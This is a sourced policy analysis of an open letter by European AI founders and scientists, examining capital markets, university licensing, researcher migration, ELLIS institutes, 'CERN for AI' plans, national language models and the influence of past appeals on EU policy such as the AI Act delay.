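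The Commission's plan for a savings and investments union, published in March 2025, includes easier rules for long-term investment, simple investment accounts for households, more workplace pensions and more joint supervision of financial markets. Ireland gave the related laws priority during its Council presidency, according to PwC Legal's *EU Inc and the 28th regime* (2026), and Parliament voted on rules to protect small investors in November. But Bologa says the single capital market is one of the projects that governments are resisting to keep local control. Luxembourg and Ireland, for example, earn a lot from investment funds that they supervise themselves.

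Expanding workplace pensions would probably help most in the long run, but it is the slowest remedy, because a worker who joins a scheme in 2028 builds up savings over 40 years. A start-up that needs €300 million in 2028 would still depend on existing Dutch, Danish and Swedish funds, insurers and foreign investors. Deeper stock markets would also help, because venture investors eventually want to sell their shares. The Swedish payments company Klarna chose New York when it listed in 2025.

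Savers could lose money. Danish and Swedish pension funds lost hundreds of millions of euros when the battery maker Northvolt, which politicians had praised as a European champion, went bankrupt in 2025. Each member lost little because the funds had spread their money widely. Someone with 2% of a €100,000 pension in start-ups would lose €2,000 if all of them failed and gain €4,000 if the investment tripled over twelve years.

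This risk is acceptable if her fund manager took it for the expected return, but much harder to justify if a government pushed the manager to buy European. The signatories want leaders to "mobilize" savings, which could mean removing obstacles or setting quotas. Removing obstacles costs savers little, but a quota would let governments use future pensioners' money for industrial policy. Fund managers who must invest by a certain date will also probably pay too much.

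### What do universities take?

When a researcher invents something at work, the university usually owns it. She has to negotiate a licence before she can start a company, and investors will not put in money until she has the licence. The university may ask for a fee, a share of the company, a percentage of its sales, or some combination. Sweden is an exception, since academics there own their inventions.

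Leading American universities often take a share of around 5% in a new company. British universities used to take 20% or more, until a government-commissioned review in 2023 recommended 10% or less for software companies and 10–25% for life sciences companies. In the EU, the share varies by country and often by university.

Suppose a university takes 20% of a start-up, which then sells 20% of itself in each of three funding rounds. The university ends up with about 10% and the founders with 41%. If the university had taken 5%, the founders would have had 49%. That difference probably wouldn't make anyone move to California. Royalties can hurt more. If a company's profit margin is 10%, a 3% royalty on sales takes 30% of its profit. Delay may be worse still, since a year of negotiation is a long time in AI.

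Universities bargain because taxpayers paid for the research and because EU state aid rules make it risky for a public university to hand valuable patents to a private firm below market value. Standard terms published in advance would solve most of these problems. A founder could accept them in a week, and the university could show that it treats everyone alike. Some German universities have tried "virtual shares", which pay the university a percentage when someone buys the company but give it no vote.

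The signatories put flexible university licensing first among the conditions for founding more deep-tech companies in Europe. It matters more for new chips or drugs than for most AI software. Such software rarely depends on one university patent, because researchers publish most new methods and European law restricts patents on software as such. ElevenLabs and Lovable, for example, did not grow out of a university licence.

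### Is the European market simply too small?

Many economists think founders leave to reach customers, regardless of the law. Science|Business' *In some cases, partial relocation is unavoidable* reports that the EIB study found access to markets and funding were the main reasons for moving. The consultancy EY interviewed 91 founders and chief executives who had moved abroad. According to SwissCore's *Why European Startups are scaling abroad*, the interviewees described the United States as a vast and coherent market with fewer legal and language barriers.

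By contrast, half of the founders in a 2026 survey by the investment firm Atomico ranked an EU-wide company structure among their top three policy priorities, IO+ reports. But that survey asked about policy, so it leaves out obstacles such as Europe's many languages. The EY interviews are more useful for explaining why founders leave, although people who have moved may give simpler reasons than they had at the time.

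Even with an EU Inc, a start-up would still have to translate its product into Hungarian and persuade a Spanish hospital to buy from a company it has never heard of. American start-ups can sell to hundreds of large companies that are used to buying new software, and many of those companies later acquire the start-ups they buy from. Government orders could replace some of the missing customers in Europe, as the signatories hope, but they would split the market further if each of the 27 governments favoured its own country's suppliers.

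Israel, with a home market of about ten million people, has had this problem for decades. Many of its founders incorporate in Delaware, put their sales staff in America and keep their engineers in Tel Aviv, and Israel has one of the strongest technology sectors in the world. Europe could accept a similar division of labour and still gain most of the jobs and know-how. It would have to give up some of the sovereignty that The54 want, because the parent companies would be subject to American courts and export controls.

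## Would new research institutes keep AI scientists in Europe?

Institutes like those The54 want would probably keep some young AI scientists in Europe and bring a few back from America. They would do less to keep experienced researchers, because the leading companies offer several times the pay and far more compute. Many of the people the signatories worry about have never left Europe but work for American companies in London, Zurich or Paris.

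### Where do researchers study and work?

The best-known figures come from NeurIPS, an AI conference that accepts only a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. Analysts at the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, sampled 675 authors from the 2019 conference and counted each as coming from the country where they took their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 17% came from Europe, but European institutions employed only 10%. American institutions employed 59%, although only 20% had taken their first degree in the United States. Some of the 10% employed in Europe were foreigners, so at least two in five of the Europeans must have worked for non-European employers.

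Atomico (2020), a venture capital firm, gives 22% and 14% for Europe, probably from the same data with Britain included. It also explains that the country of work is where the employer has its headquarters. A French scientist at Google's laboratory in Zurich therefore counts as working in America, so the figures fit the letter's complaint about "foreign companies" better than the usual idea of a brain drain.

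The Paulson Institute repeated the exercise with authors from the 2022 conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that researchers had become less mobile and that continental Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* found that Germany and France were keeping clearly more of their own researchers, though the samples for single countries are small. Outside universities, most of the top researchers in Europe worked for American companies.

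More recent data cover far more people but measure them less precisely. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a study for the Berlin think tank Interface, used online professional profiles of 1.6 million people who work with AI to compare April 2024 with September 2025. A language model sorted the profiles by type of work, and was correct in 80 of 100 test cases. The study found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the period it covered.

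This is good news for Europe, but the margin is very small and comes mainly from a steep fall in moves to America, as Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026) explains. The same article reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany and fell by 45% in France. The French figure is hard to believe, because the country has dozens of AI laboratories and its visas for skilled workers fell by only 8%. Changes in how people describe themselves online, or in how the model sorted them, probably explain much of the reported fall.

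Europe also could not catch up just by bringing its own people home. *Is America's loss really Europe's gain?* (Candelon, Cavin and Zuluaga Martínez, 2025) puts about 60% of the world's top 2,000 AI researchers in the United States, and only a fifth of those, around 240 people, come from continental Europe. At laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, fewer than 1% of AI specialists have a first degree from the EU, and most of the foreigners come from China and India. The letter's chapter title, "Flagship Institutions for European Talent", is too narrow, because an institute that wanted the best staff would have to recruit heavily in Asia.

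### Why do they leave?

Pay is the most obvious reason to leave. According to Kiorri's *The AI brain drain* (2026), American salaries for comparable AI jobs are typically 30–70% higher than in most of Europe, and shares widen the gap. Senior engineers earn $90,000–150,000 in western and northern Europe, and often much less than $100,000 in the south and east. Candelon and colleagues find that European associate professors earn half as much as those at top American institutions, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and that public research grants in computer science are also about half as large.

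Many researchers also want to work on the largest models, and only a few companies have the chips for that. According to recruiters in a survey that Candelon and colleagues cite, nearly a third of foreign AI specialists went to America for its career opportunities, including the chance to start a company. But the recruiters were reporting other people's reasons, and good surveys of European AI scientists who left are scarce.

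People who move in the other direction give different reasons. Pal and Schneider interviewed tech workers who mentioned quality of life, safety and worries about American immigration rules. The data end just as the American government announced a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas, so these reasons may matter more now. But the consultancy BCG found in 2026 that the United States had kept or extended its lead in most categories of skilled migrants, which suggests that pay and opportunity still outweigh the politics.

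Borders can matter little in AI scientists' careers. In late 2024 OpenAI opened an office in Zurich with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind there, and Meta hired all three about six months later. But foreign laboratories also train people whom Europe later needs. One of Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and the other two from Meta's laboratory in Paris. If Meta had never come to Paris, those two might have moved to California, and Mistral might not exist.

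Once researchers have settled abroad, few return. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at such institutions six years later. Only ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, but one of them was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Europeans may behave differently, since they face less suspicion in America and can go home more easily. On this evidence, though, an institute should try to recruit people soon after their doctorate, and even a few returning scientists can matter a great deal.

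### The ELLIS Institutes

The signatories call for "heavily funded, elite centers of gravity" with durable public funding and close ties to companies. They do not say how many institutes they want, how large each should be or who would choose the sites.

Their model grew out of a 2018 open letter, in which machine-learning researchers including Schölkopf warned that Europe was losing its best people to American companies and proposed a European laboratory with several sites. ELLIS began as a network that December. Most of its sites are "units", which ELLIS describes as local hubs where leading scientists work together, usually at universities that already employ them. Very few are ELLIS Institutes, which are new organisations with their own money and staff.

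The first institute is in Tübingen. In January 2022, the Hector Foundation, a private charity, agreed to give it €100 million over ten years, according to ELLIS (2022). Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* reports that the state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million. The institute opened in 2023 as a non-profit company under Schölkopf. Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* names four group leaders who joined that autumn and gives a target of up to 15.

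ELLIS Institute Tübingen is recruiting again. Its October 2026 call, *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*, offers six-year posts with full academic freedom and no teaching. Group leaders can also hold a professorship at the university or a post at the neighbouring Max Planck institute, which comes with extra research money and a route to a permanent job.

The Finnish institute, by contrast, opened in 2025 and connects all 13 of the country's universities (Tech.eu, *Finland's new AI powerhouse*, 2025). Its group leaders are professors at those universities. According to ELLIS (2024), the government promised €10 million a year for 2025–2028 and €6 million to start. The foundation of Peter Sarlin, who co-founded Silo AI and sold it to the American chipmaker AMD, added €10 million for professorships.

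Neither institute shows that the signatories' funding plan works. A private donor pays for 80% of the Tübingen institute, and the national government pays for most of the Finnish one. EU money reaches them mainly through grants to individual researchers, such as the €2.5 million that Samuel Kaski, the Finnish institute's director, received from the European Research Council. The Finnish government has also promised funding for only four years, which is too short to be called "durable".

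The new institutes have recruited well so far. The first Finnish call attracted 360 applications and led to nine appointments from around the world, according to Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators*. The Tübingen institute recruited Jonas Geiping from the University of Maryland and T. Konstantin Rusch from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These hires are promising young scientists, the group such institutes should find easiest to attract. Some would probably have found a good post in Europe anyway, so the number of hires overstates the institutes' effect.

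There is much less evidence about companies. The University of Eastern Finland's *ELLIS Institute Finland opens second call for principal investigators* (2025) says industrial collaborations are "taking shape". Both institutes are too young for a fair count of spin-offs, since a research group usually needs several years to produce one.

### What would a "CERN for AI" add?

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is Europe's favourite example of pooled research. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, promised something similar for AI in July 2024, but her listeners imagined very different institutions. *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024) compared several rival proposals that same month.

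| Plan | What it would build | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | One institute with up to 15 research groups | €125 million over ten years |
| ELLIS Institute Finland | Research groups at 13 universities | €56 million, mostly for 2025–2028 |
| RAISE pilot (Commission) | Grants and a secretariat, but no new building | €107 million |
| EDIRAS (the Commission's science advisers) | A distributed institute to help all sciences use AI | No figure |
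| "CERN for AI" (Centre for Future Generations) | A laboratory that trains frontier models and makes them trustworthy | €30–35 billion over three years |
| "AI moonshot" (CLAIRE and euRobotics) | A very large programme for AI research | €100 billion |

The €100 billion request comes from CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories, and the robotics association euRobotics, according to Science|Business' *Science advisors back call for ‘CERN for AI’ to aid research*. The most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a joint undertaking, the same legal form as EuroHPC JU, with several tiers of membership so that only trusted countries would see sensitive technology. Most of the money would come from the EU and the member countries. The plan would cost €10–12 billion a year, more than the €7.4 billion a year that the Commission wants for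 all digital technology.

Particle physics is also a misleading comparison. No company offers physicists millions to find new particles, and CERN's main tunnel has been useful for decades. A frontier AI laboratory would have to replace its chips every few years and constantly compete with companies to keep its staff. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory might be a better precedent. It is smaller, many governments fund it together, and most of its scientists must leave after nine years, so they take what they have learned back to universities across Europe.

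The Commission has delivered much less than von der Leyen's promise suggested. It launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025, but an official said in Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) that it would create no new physical institute. Its grants mostly help scientists in other fields use AI, for example to automate laboratories. The part closest to what the signatories want is a pilot for a consortium of leading AI research institutes. The pilot's €17 million budget (DevelopmentAid, *Apply AI*) would fund Tübingen for about sixteen months.

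Some researchers liked the idea but not the amount of funding. Nathan Benaich, an AI investor, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI are "perpetually 10-100 times too small". Other critics pointed out that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *The RAISE Trilemma* that a network cannot do the work of a frontier laboratory. At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and recruiting an advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The Commission wants to expand RAISE in the next long-term budget, so the signatories could try to reshape it to fit their goals instead of asking for something separate.

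### Are there really 35 national language models?

No public list supports the headline figure of 35 in Kostanic's interview with Sankowski, but 20 national models are easy to name:

- Poland has Bielik and PLLuM, Germany Teuken and Soofi, Italy Minerva and Velvet, Finland Poro and Viking, and Greece Meltemi and Krikri.
- Bulgaria has BgGPT, the Netherlands GPT-NL, Sweden GPT-SW3, Spain Salamandra, Portugal Amália, Slovenia GaMS, Latvia TildeOpen, Hungary PULI, France Lucie and Romania OpenLLM-Ro.

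That makes 20 models from 15 EU countries, not counting every version or smaller university projects. A total of 35 is therefore plausible, depending on what counts as a national model. Some teams adapted existing models. The first Bielik builds on a Mistral model, BgGPT on Google's Gemma and Krikri on Meta's Llama. Adapting an existing model to Bulgarian is cheap and useful, and it duplicates little of the work done for Greek.

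Sankowski is right that none of the 20 competes with the leading American models as a general tool, but merging them would not produce one that does. The Dutch government gave GPT-NL €13.5 million, and Portugal planned €5.5 million for Amália. Even at €15 million each, which is probably too high, 35 projects would together cost €525 million, or about a twentieth of what the "CERN for AI" would cost in a single year. The more serious waste is of expertise, because perhaps only a few hundred Europeans know how to train a large model well, and they work in small teams that solve the same problems separately.

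Europeans have tried pooling their resources. OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, has 20 partners and a budget of €37 million, less than €2 million per partner, to build open models for all the EU's official languages. One joint project is better than 20 separate ones, but the budget is still far too small for a frontier model, and most of the partners also have projects of their own.

Governments would probably split new institutes between countries as well. A government that pays for a flagship institute will want it, or at least a branch of it, at home. In 2005 the Commission proposed a European Institute of Technology, which politicians compared to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It became a head office in Budapest that funds networks across the continent. The EU has since spread its AI factories over many countries and plans to do the same with its gigafactories.

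This isn't inevitable. The European Research Council's panels choose the best proposals without national quotas, and winners can take their grants to another country. But most of the money goes to countries that are already strong in research, and Poland or Romania might not accept that for an expensive institute. It may be easier for institutes to pool resources themselves, since they don't need 27 governments to agree on a site. In May 2026, ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Kyutai, a privately funded laboratory in Paris, launched a Franco-German partnership on AI for machines that act in the physical world, according to the Tübingen institute's announcement.

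### Can an institute match a company's offer?

The Tübingen call promises "globally competitive packages" but does not specify a salary or number of chips. A full professor in Germany usually earns around €100,000–150,000. Suppose the institute pays a senior group leader €200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share-based pay alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so €900,000 a year is a cautious guess for a rival offer.

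If the institute has 15 groups, its €12.5 million a year gives each group about €830,000 to cover everything from doctoral students to travel. A group that spends a fifth of this on compute at €2 per chip-hour can keep about ten H100s running all year. A senior team at a large company might have 500 or many more.

| | Institute | Leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per year | €200,000 | €900,000, mostly in shares |
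| Chips running all year | about 10, plus any public supercomputer time | 500 or more |
| Choice of topic | The scientist's | Largely the company's |
| Freedom to publish | Full | Limited |
| Security | Six years, possibly a permanent post | Until plans change |

Matching the pay would cost the institute an extra €700,000 per group leader, or €10.5 million a year for 15. That is most of Tübingen's budget but little for the EU. The obstacle is political, because a public researcher would then earn about twice as much as von der Leyen. Compute is the bigger expense, because giving a group 500 chips all year costs almost €9 million, more than twelve times the extra pay for its leader.

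Public supercomputers could provide part of this. Fifteen groups with 500 chips each would use almost a third of JUPITER. The computing time that the EU and governments plan to buy in the gigafactories' opening phase would supply about 45 such groups at the same price per hour, if no one else used it. Reserving some of that time for the institutes would probably do more to attract scientists than constructing another building.

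Ten institutes of Tübingen's size, with matching pay and 500 chips per group, would cost roughly €1.5 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the Commission's digital window and far less than a "CERN for AI" would cost. The institutes could run serious experiments with those chips but could not train a frontier model, so a scientist who wants to work on the largest training runs would still leave.

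However, an institute that paid €350,000 and had enough chips for good experiments could probably keep many scientists without matching the full offer. Many accept lower pay in return for choosing their own questions and publishing the results, and some don't want to raise children in San Francisco. Letting scientists work part-time for a company, as Schölkopf has done with Amazon, would also help, although close ties can easily turn an institute into a place where companies recruit.

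### Would universities spend the money better?

The case for spending the money at universities is strong because most future AI researchers study there. An institute whose scientists do not teach can take the best teachers away from students. Candelon and colleagues argue that Europe should first raise academic pay in AI and offer larger grants. They find no EU institution among the world's top 50 for AI by citations. Two of the three writers are consultants at a firm that could win work from such reforms, but the gap in pay and grants is real. Others doubt that the EU needs new bodies. In Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025), one critic recommends building on EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel".

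Switzerland is evidence for this argument. Professors at its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, teach as they would at an ordinary university, but they are paid well and receive generous core funding. The institutes attract scientists from all over Europe, and American companies have opened laboratories nearby to hire their graduates. But Kiorri notes that even such hubs lose experienced people to the United States.

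The usual reply is that most EU universities can't do what the Swiss do. Public pay scales limit salaries, appointments can take more than a year, and a university that pays an AI professor three times as much as a historian will face objections from the historian. Grants don't solve this either. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained to Science|Business that Horizon Europe projects running in 2025 had fixed their plans before ChatGPT appeared and could barely change them. An institute with its own budget could drop an outdated topic within weeks.

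The Finnish arrangement avoids much of this conflict. The institute supplies research money and strong colleagues, while the universities get professors who train Finnish students. It is probably a better model for the EU than Tübingen, because it would let a scientist in Bucharest or Porto join a flagship institute without leaving the local university. It also gives governments less reason to fight over where to put a building. But each country might again appoint its own people, so an international panel would have to choose the group leaders, and the EU should pay only for those the panel selects.

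## Have appeals like this changed EU policy?

Open letters from European companies and scientists have probably sped up a few EU decisions on AI, but none has clearly caused one. Most asked for things that the Commission or several governments were already considering. The Polish prime minister replied quickly to the 2026 letter and announced an AI summit, but he had called for much the same things before the letter reached the press.

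ELLIS, the signatories' model for new institutes, is perhaps the best result of any such appeal, but the scientists who called for it in 2018 mostly built it themselves. The EU contributed less, giving about €50 million in 2020 to networks linking existing AI centres. Around 2023, CLAIRE, a network of AI laboratories, complained in *AI made in Europe* that investment in European AI had "mostly failed". It blamed the use of many modest grants and the belief that coordinating scattered projects would produce large effects. The Commission's RAISE pilot still follows roughly the approach that CLAIRE criticised.

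### Six appeals in 26 months

Meta coordinated the September 2024 letter, which companies such as Spotify and Ericsson signed. Total Telecom's *Leading tech firms urge EU for regulatory cohesion on AI* reports that researchers also signed and that the letter appeared in the Financial Times. The signatories wanted clear and consistent rules, especially on using European data to train AI. Meta had an immediate reason to ask, because Ireland's data-protection authority had persuaded it in June 2024 to postpone training its models on European users' public posts.

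Meta got most of what it wanted within nine months of the letter. In December 2024, the EU's data-protection authorities issued a joint opinion accepting that "legitimate interest" could justify AI training under certain conditions, and Meta began using the posts in May 2025. But the Irish authority had requested that opinion about two weeks before the letter appeared, so the letter didn't start the process. It may have made the authorities more aware of the consequences of a refusal.

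In March 2025, nearly 100 organisations, including Airbus and OVHcloud, signed a letter to the Commission in support of EuroStack. They wanted public buyers to favour European products, and they wanted to connect Europe's existing digital infrastructure. EuroStack's *European Industry Calls for Strong Commitment to Sovereign Digital Infrastructure* puts AI in quotation marks and describes it as only one way to close the competitiveness gap. The54 has a different priority, although Octave Klaba, whose company OVHcloud backed EuroStack, also signed the newer letter.

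The Commission has since addressed public cloud purchasing in its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, but EuroStack deserves little of the credit. In September 2024, six months before the EuroStack letter, Ursula von der Leyen had already asked her technology commissioner to prepare such a law.

In July 2025, more than 40 company heads asked the Commission to pause the AI Act. In 2026, 75 company heads wrote in February and seven in May. The seven ran ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, which together employ nearly a million people, according to IO+'s *Europe’s tech leaders issue warning* (2026). They wanted a single market for technology and capital, a common industrial policy and faster decisions. They also asked for American-style state support and looser merger rules, according to European Business Magazine. The Commission had used those rules to block Siemens's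 rail merger with the French company Alstom in 2019.

The May appeal has no obvious result of its own so far. The Commission had already been reviewing its merger guidelines for a year when the seven wrote. Since then, governments have moved in the opposite direction on company law, replacing the central register for EU Inc with 27 national ones. But the seven don't depend much on open letters to reach the Commission. A photograph in IO+'s article shows von der Leyen with representatives of six of their companies.

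### What is new about The54?

Scientists make up almost half of The54, a much larger share than in the company letters. They have made such appeals before, as with ELLIS and CLAIRE. Signing jointly with founders helps mainly with the demands for institutes and data, because companies alone would look as if they were asking for free research.

The spread of countries is more unusual. The seven companies behind the May appeal are based in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland, all of which joined the EU before 2004. The54 has signatories in all 27 member states, which matters because any one government can block the EU's long-term budget. A Bulgarian prime minister who sees AI funding as a subsidy for Paris and Munich might listen to Hristo Borisov, who built Payhawk in Sofia. But Borisov and the other signatories would have to lobby their own governments, and so far activity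 is visible only in Warsaw.

The budget deadline also makes this letter easier to judge than the earlier ones. The final budget deal will either include a dedicated amount for AI or not, whereas nobody can say exactly when Europe has started to act "as one", as the seven company heads asked. The first sign was poor. On 21 November, three days after The54 released the letter, Costa presented the negotiating box that would cut the competitiveness heading by about 16%. His team must have settled most of its figures before the letter came out, so the cut is weak evidence of whether he was persuaded, and the December summit will be a fairer test.

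### Did company heads delay the AI Act?

The July 2025 letter is the best candidate for an appeal that worked. It was organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies that the American investment firm General Catalyst helped to set up. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral, Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa. They asked for a two-year pause on the rules for general-purpose models, which were about to take effect, and on the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The Commission refused the next day, but proposed a delay less than five months later.

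| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, says she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards are late |
| Late June 2025 | Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, calls for a pause |
| 3 July 2025 | The company heads publish their letter |
| 4 July 2025 | A Commission spokesman rules out any pause or grace period |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin on schedule |
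| 16 September 2025 | The Commission opens a consultation on the Digital Omnibus, and Mario Draghi backs a pause for high-risk systems |
| 18 November 2025 | France and Germany ask for a 12-month delay for high-risk systems |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI part enters into force |

The first two rows weaken the case for crediting the letter. Virkkunen had raised the possibility of a delay about a month before the company heads wrote, and a head of government had already demanded one. The Commission's refusal on 4 July was therefore firmer than its real position, perhaps because officials wanted companies to keep preparing for duties that were only weeks away.

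The companies also got only part of what they asked for. They wanted a 24-month pause on both sets of duties, but the Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months. Developers of general-purpose models got no pause, and their duties started 30 days after the letter. If the letter had been the main cause, the outcome would probably have been closer to the request.

Late standards explain the outcome better, because they affected high-risk systems, the ones whose dates moved. The Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only after it had confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and governments then replaced this with fixed dates. The letter could not have made the standards late, and without the standards the Commission would have needed some delay anyway.

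The Trump administration criticised EU digital rules from its first weeks in office, and in April 2025 American officials wrote to the Commission to object to the planned code of practice for general-purpose models. Yet the duties for those models hardly changed. American pressure probably made the Commission keener on simplification in general, and it may have had more effect on matters outside the AI Act, but it doesn't explain well why makers of exam software got extra time and OpenAI did not.

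Draghi's influence is harder to assess because he and the company heads said much the same thing. Von der Leyen had commissioned his 2024 report, which criticised the burden of EU technology rules, so officials could not easily ignore it. In a September 2025 speech, he supported a pause in the rules for high-risk systems only, close to what the Commission proposed two months later. Draghi probably had more influence than the company heads' letter, though the letter may have made it easier for France and Germany to support a pause.

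Other appeals opposed the delay. *An open letter on the urgent need to regulate digital technologies*, from CAIML, an AI centre at the Vienna University of Technology, asked the EU to stand by its digital rules, including the AI Act. It described EU rules as possibly "one of the last lines of defence" against concentrated political and economic power. The Commission still went ahead with changing the Act. Anyone who credits the company letter with the delay has to explain why this one had so little effect. The simplest explanation is that standards were late, so officials needed a delay, and the company letter happened to ask for one.

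The EU would therefore very probably have delayed the high-risk duties even without the July letter. The letter may have lengthened the delay by a few months or led to an earlier proposal, and either would still be worth a lot to the companies concerned.

### A reply from Warsaw

The letter got wide coverage. Euronews' *Europe’s AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) appeared in more than ten languages on the day of its release. The most substantial reaction came a day later from Donald Tusk. Rzeczpospolita's *Tusk chce zorganizować europejski szczyt AI w Polsce. Wskazał kluczowe cele* (2026) ("Tusk wants to organise a European AI summit in Poland") presents the high-level summit planned for early 2027 as a response to the letter. Tusk also asked other European leaders to join the initiative and promised coordinated action instead of another set of declarations.

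He had two projects in mind. The first, "EMBL for AI", named after the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, would combine researchers, compute and capital in one world-class centre that develops European AI models. The second, "Airbus for AI", would be a European consortium for AI in industry and in machines that act in the physical world, such as robots.

Both names are a little misleading. The molecular biology laboratory does research and trains scientists, while Tusk's centre would build models that Europe could rely on. If he means models that compete with the leading American ones, the cost would be closer to that of the "CERN for AI" plan. Airbus showed that European governments can build a world-class manufacturer together, but their support for it also led to a 17-year trade dispute with the United States.

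It isn't clear that the letter changed Tusk's mind. On 14 November, four days before its release, Warsaw Business Journal's *Tusk issues statement proposing unification of Europe on AI race* (2026) reported that he wanted leading AI institutes, a working 28th regime and joint investment by all 27 countries. These proposals cover much of The54's programme. He might have already seen the letter, which is dated October, or the signatories might have taken up ideas already circulating in Warsaw. Sankowski runs a Polish state research institute, so the signatories and Tusk's government probably had some contact. Tusk announced a summit with two named projects within a day of the letter's release, which suggests that his office had prepared it earlier.

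The letter's most useful effect may be to let Tusk cite support from across Europe. When a Polish prime minister proposes an expensive common laboratory, other governments may assume that he wants it in Warsaw. They have less reason to suspect that of 59 signatories from every member state. But Tusk's government also defends regional funds in the budget talks. His willingness to give up some of that money for AI would be a better measure of the letter's influence than a summit.

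IO+ and Rzeczpospolita mention no reply from the Commission or Parliament and no criticism of the letter, but both covered it within a day of its release. Opponents have had little reason to attack it, since The54 did not name a sum to take from other programmes or a legal protection to remove.

### What were leaders already doing about AI?

EU leaders discussed AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November, five days before the letter's release. Costa had announced on 3 November that the meeting would concentrate on AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes the meeting as the leaders' first in-depth discussion of AI. They also discussed Ukraine and agreed who would represent Europe in peace talks.

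*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders heard from two outsiders. They were Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, which took part in both the July 2025 and May 2026 appeals, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who has warned that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control. The leaders heard a founder's case for investing more and a scientist's case for caution, which is a better balance than The54's letter offers.

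Much of what Costa said afterwards matched the letter. He wanted faster adoption, fewer critical dependencies and more public and private investment, and said the European Competitiveness Fund would play a decisive role. But eight days later, he proposed cutting the budget heading that contains the fund.

Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needs at least €500 billion in investment for technological sovereignty and promised a financing proposal. This sum is nearly ten times what the Commission's budget plan sets aside in its digital window, so most of the money would have to come from companies, banks and national governments. Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December. Costa said leaders would discuss AI again in February 2027.

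All of this happened before 18 November. The54 might have had some influence if it had already sent its letter to some leaders in October, but there's no sign of that in the coverage. It seems more likely that The54 joined the debate just after leaders had started to take an interest. That is often the best time to send a letter, but it makes the letter's own effect hard to identify.

### What would a yearly review add?

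The fifth demand is for leaders to review public targets for investment, compute, talent and adoption every year. It would cost the least of the demands and has attracted the least attention. Leaders would presumably have to explain themselves if they fell short. The AI discussions in November 2026 and February 2027 already provide part of a regular review by leaders, but there are no agreed targets for AI yet.

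The EU does have related targets in all four areas. Most are too broad to show whether Europe is doing well in AI.

| Area | Existing EU target | Where Europe stands |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | More than €20 billion a year for AI, from public and private sources | Auditors found in 2024 that the EU did not track it properly |
| Compute | At least triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years | About 5% of the world's AI compute between 2022 and mid-2026 |
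| Talent | 20 million information-technology specialists by 2030 | About 10 million in 2024 |
| Adoption | 75% of firms using cloud services, big data or AI by 2030 | 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025 |

Europe could reach the 75% adoption target with cloud services alone while most firms still used no AI, because a firm counts if it uses any one of the three technologies. Under the talent target, a person who maintains a company's network counts the same as one who can train a large model. The compute target covers data centres in general.

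The investment target dates from 2018, before ChatGPT. The European Court of Auditors criticised it in 2024 as vague and out of date, and found that the Commission could not show how much national governments were contributing. A new target would need to specify which spending counts.

The Commission already reports annually on the adoption and talent targets, which are part of its Digital Decade programme. National governments draw up plans to meet them but face no penalty if they fail. Under The54's proposal, heads of government would discuss the results. That might make national ministries take the targets more seriously, because officials will usually want a number to look better if their prime minister has to defend it in front of 26 other leaders.

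### Do published targets change what governments do?

Europe has tried a very similar approach to the fifth demand before. In March 2000, EU leaders met in Lisbon and promised to make Europe the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. They set targets and agreed to review progress at a summit every spring. In 2002 they added a target to spend 3% of GDP on research and development.

The results were poor. Research spending was about 1.8% of GDP when leaders set the target and about 2.2% in 2023, more than a decade after the deadline. The reviews also competed with other events for leaders' attention. The spring summit of 2003 opened just as the Iraq war began, and leaders had little interest in discussing research policy. In 2004 Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, led a review that blamed governments for lacking determination and recommended ranking countries publicly. The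 Commission decided against rankings, partly because governments disliked them.

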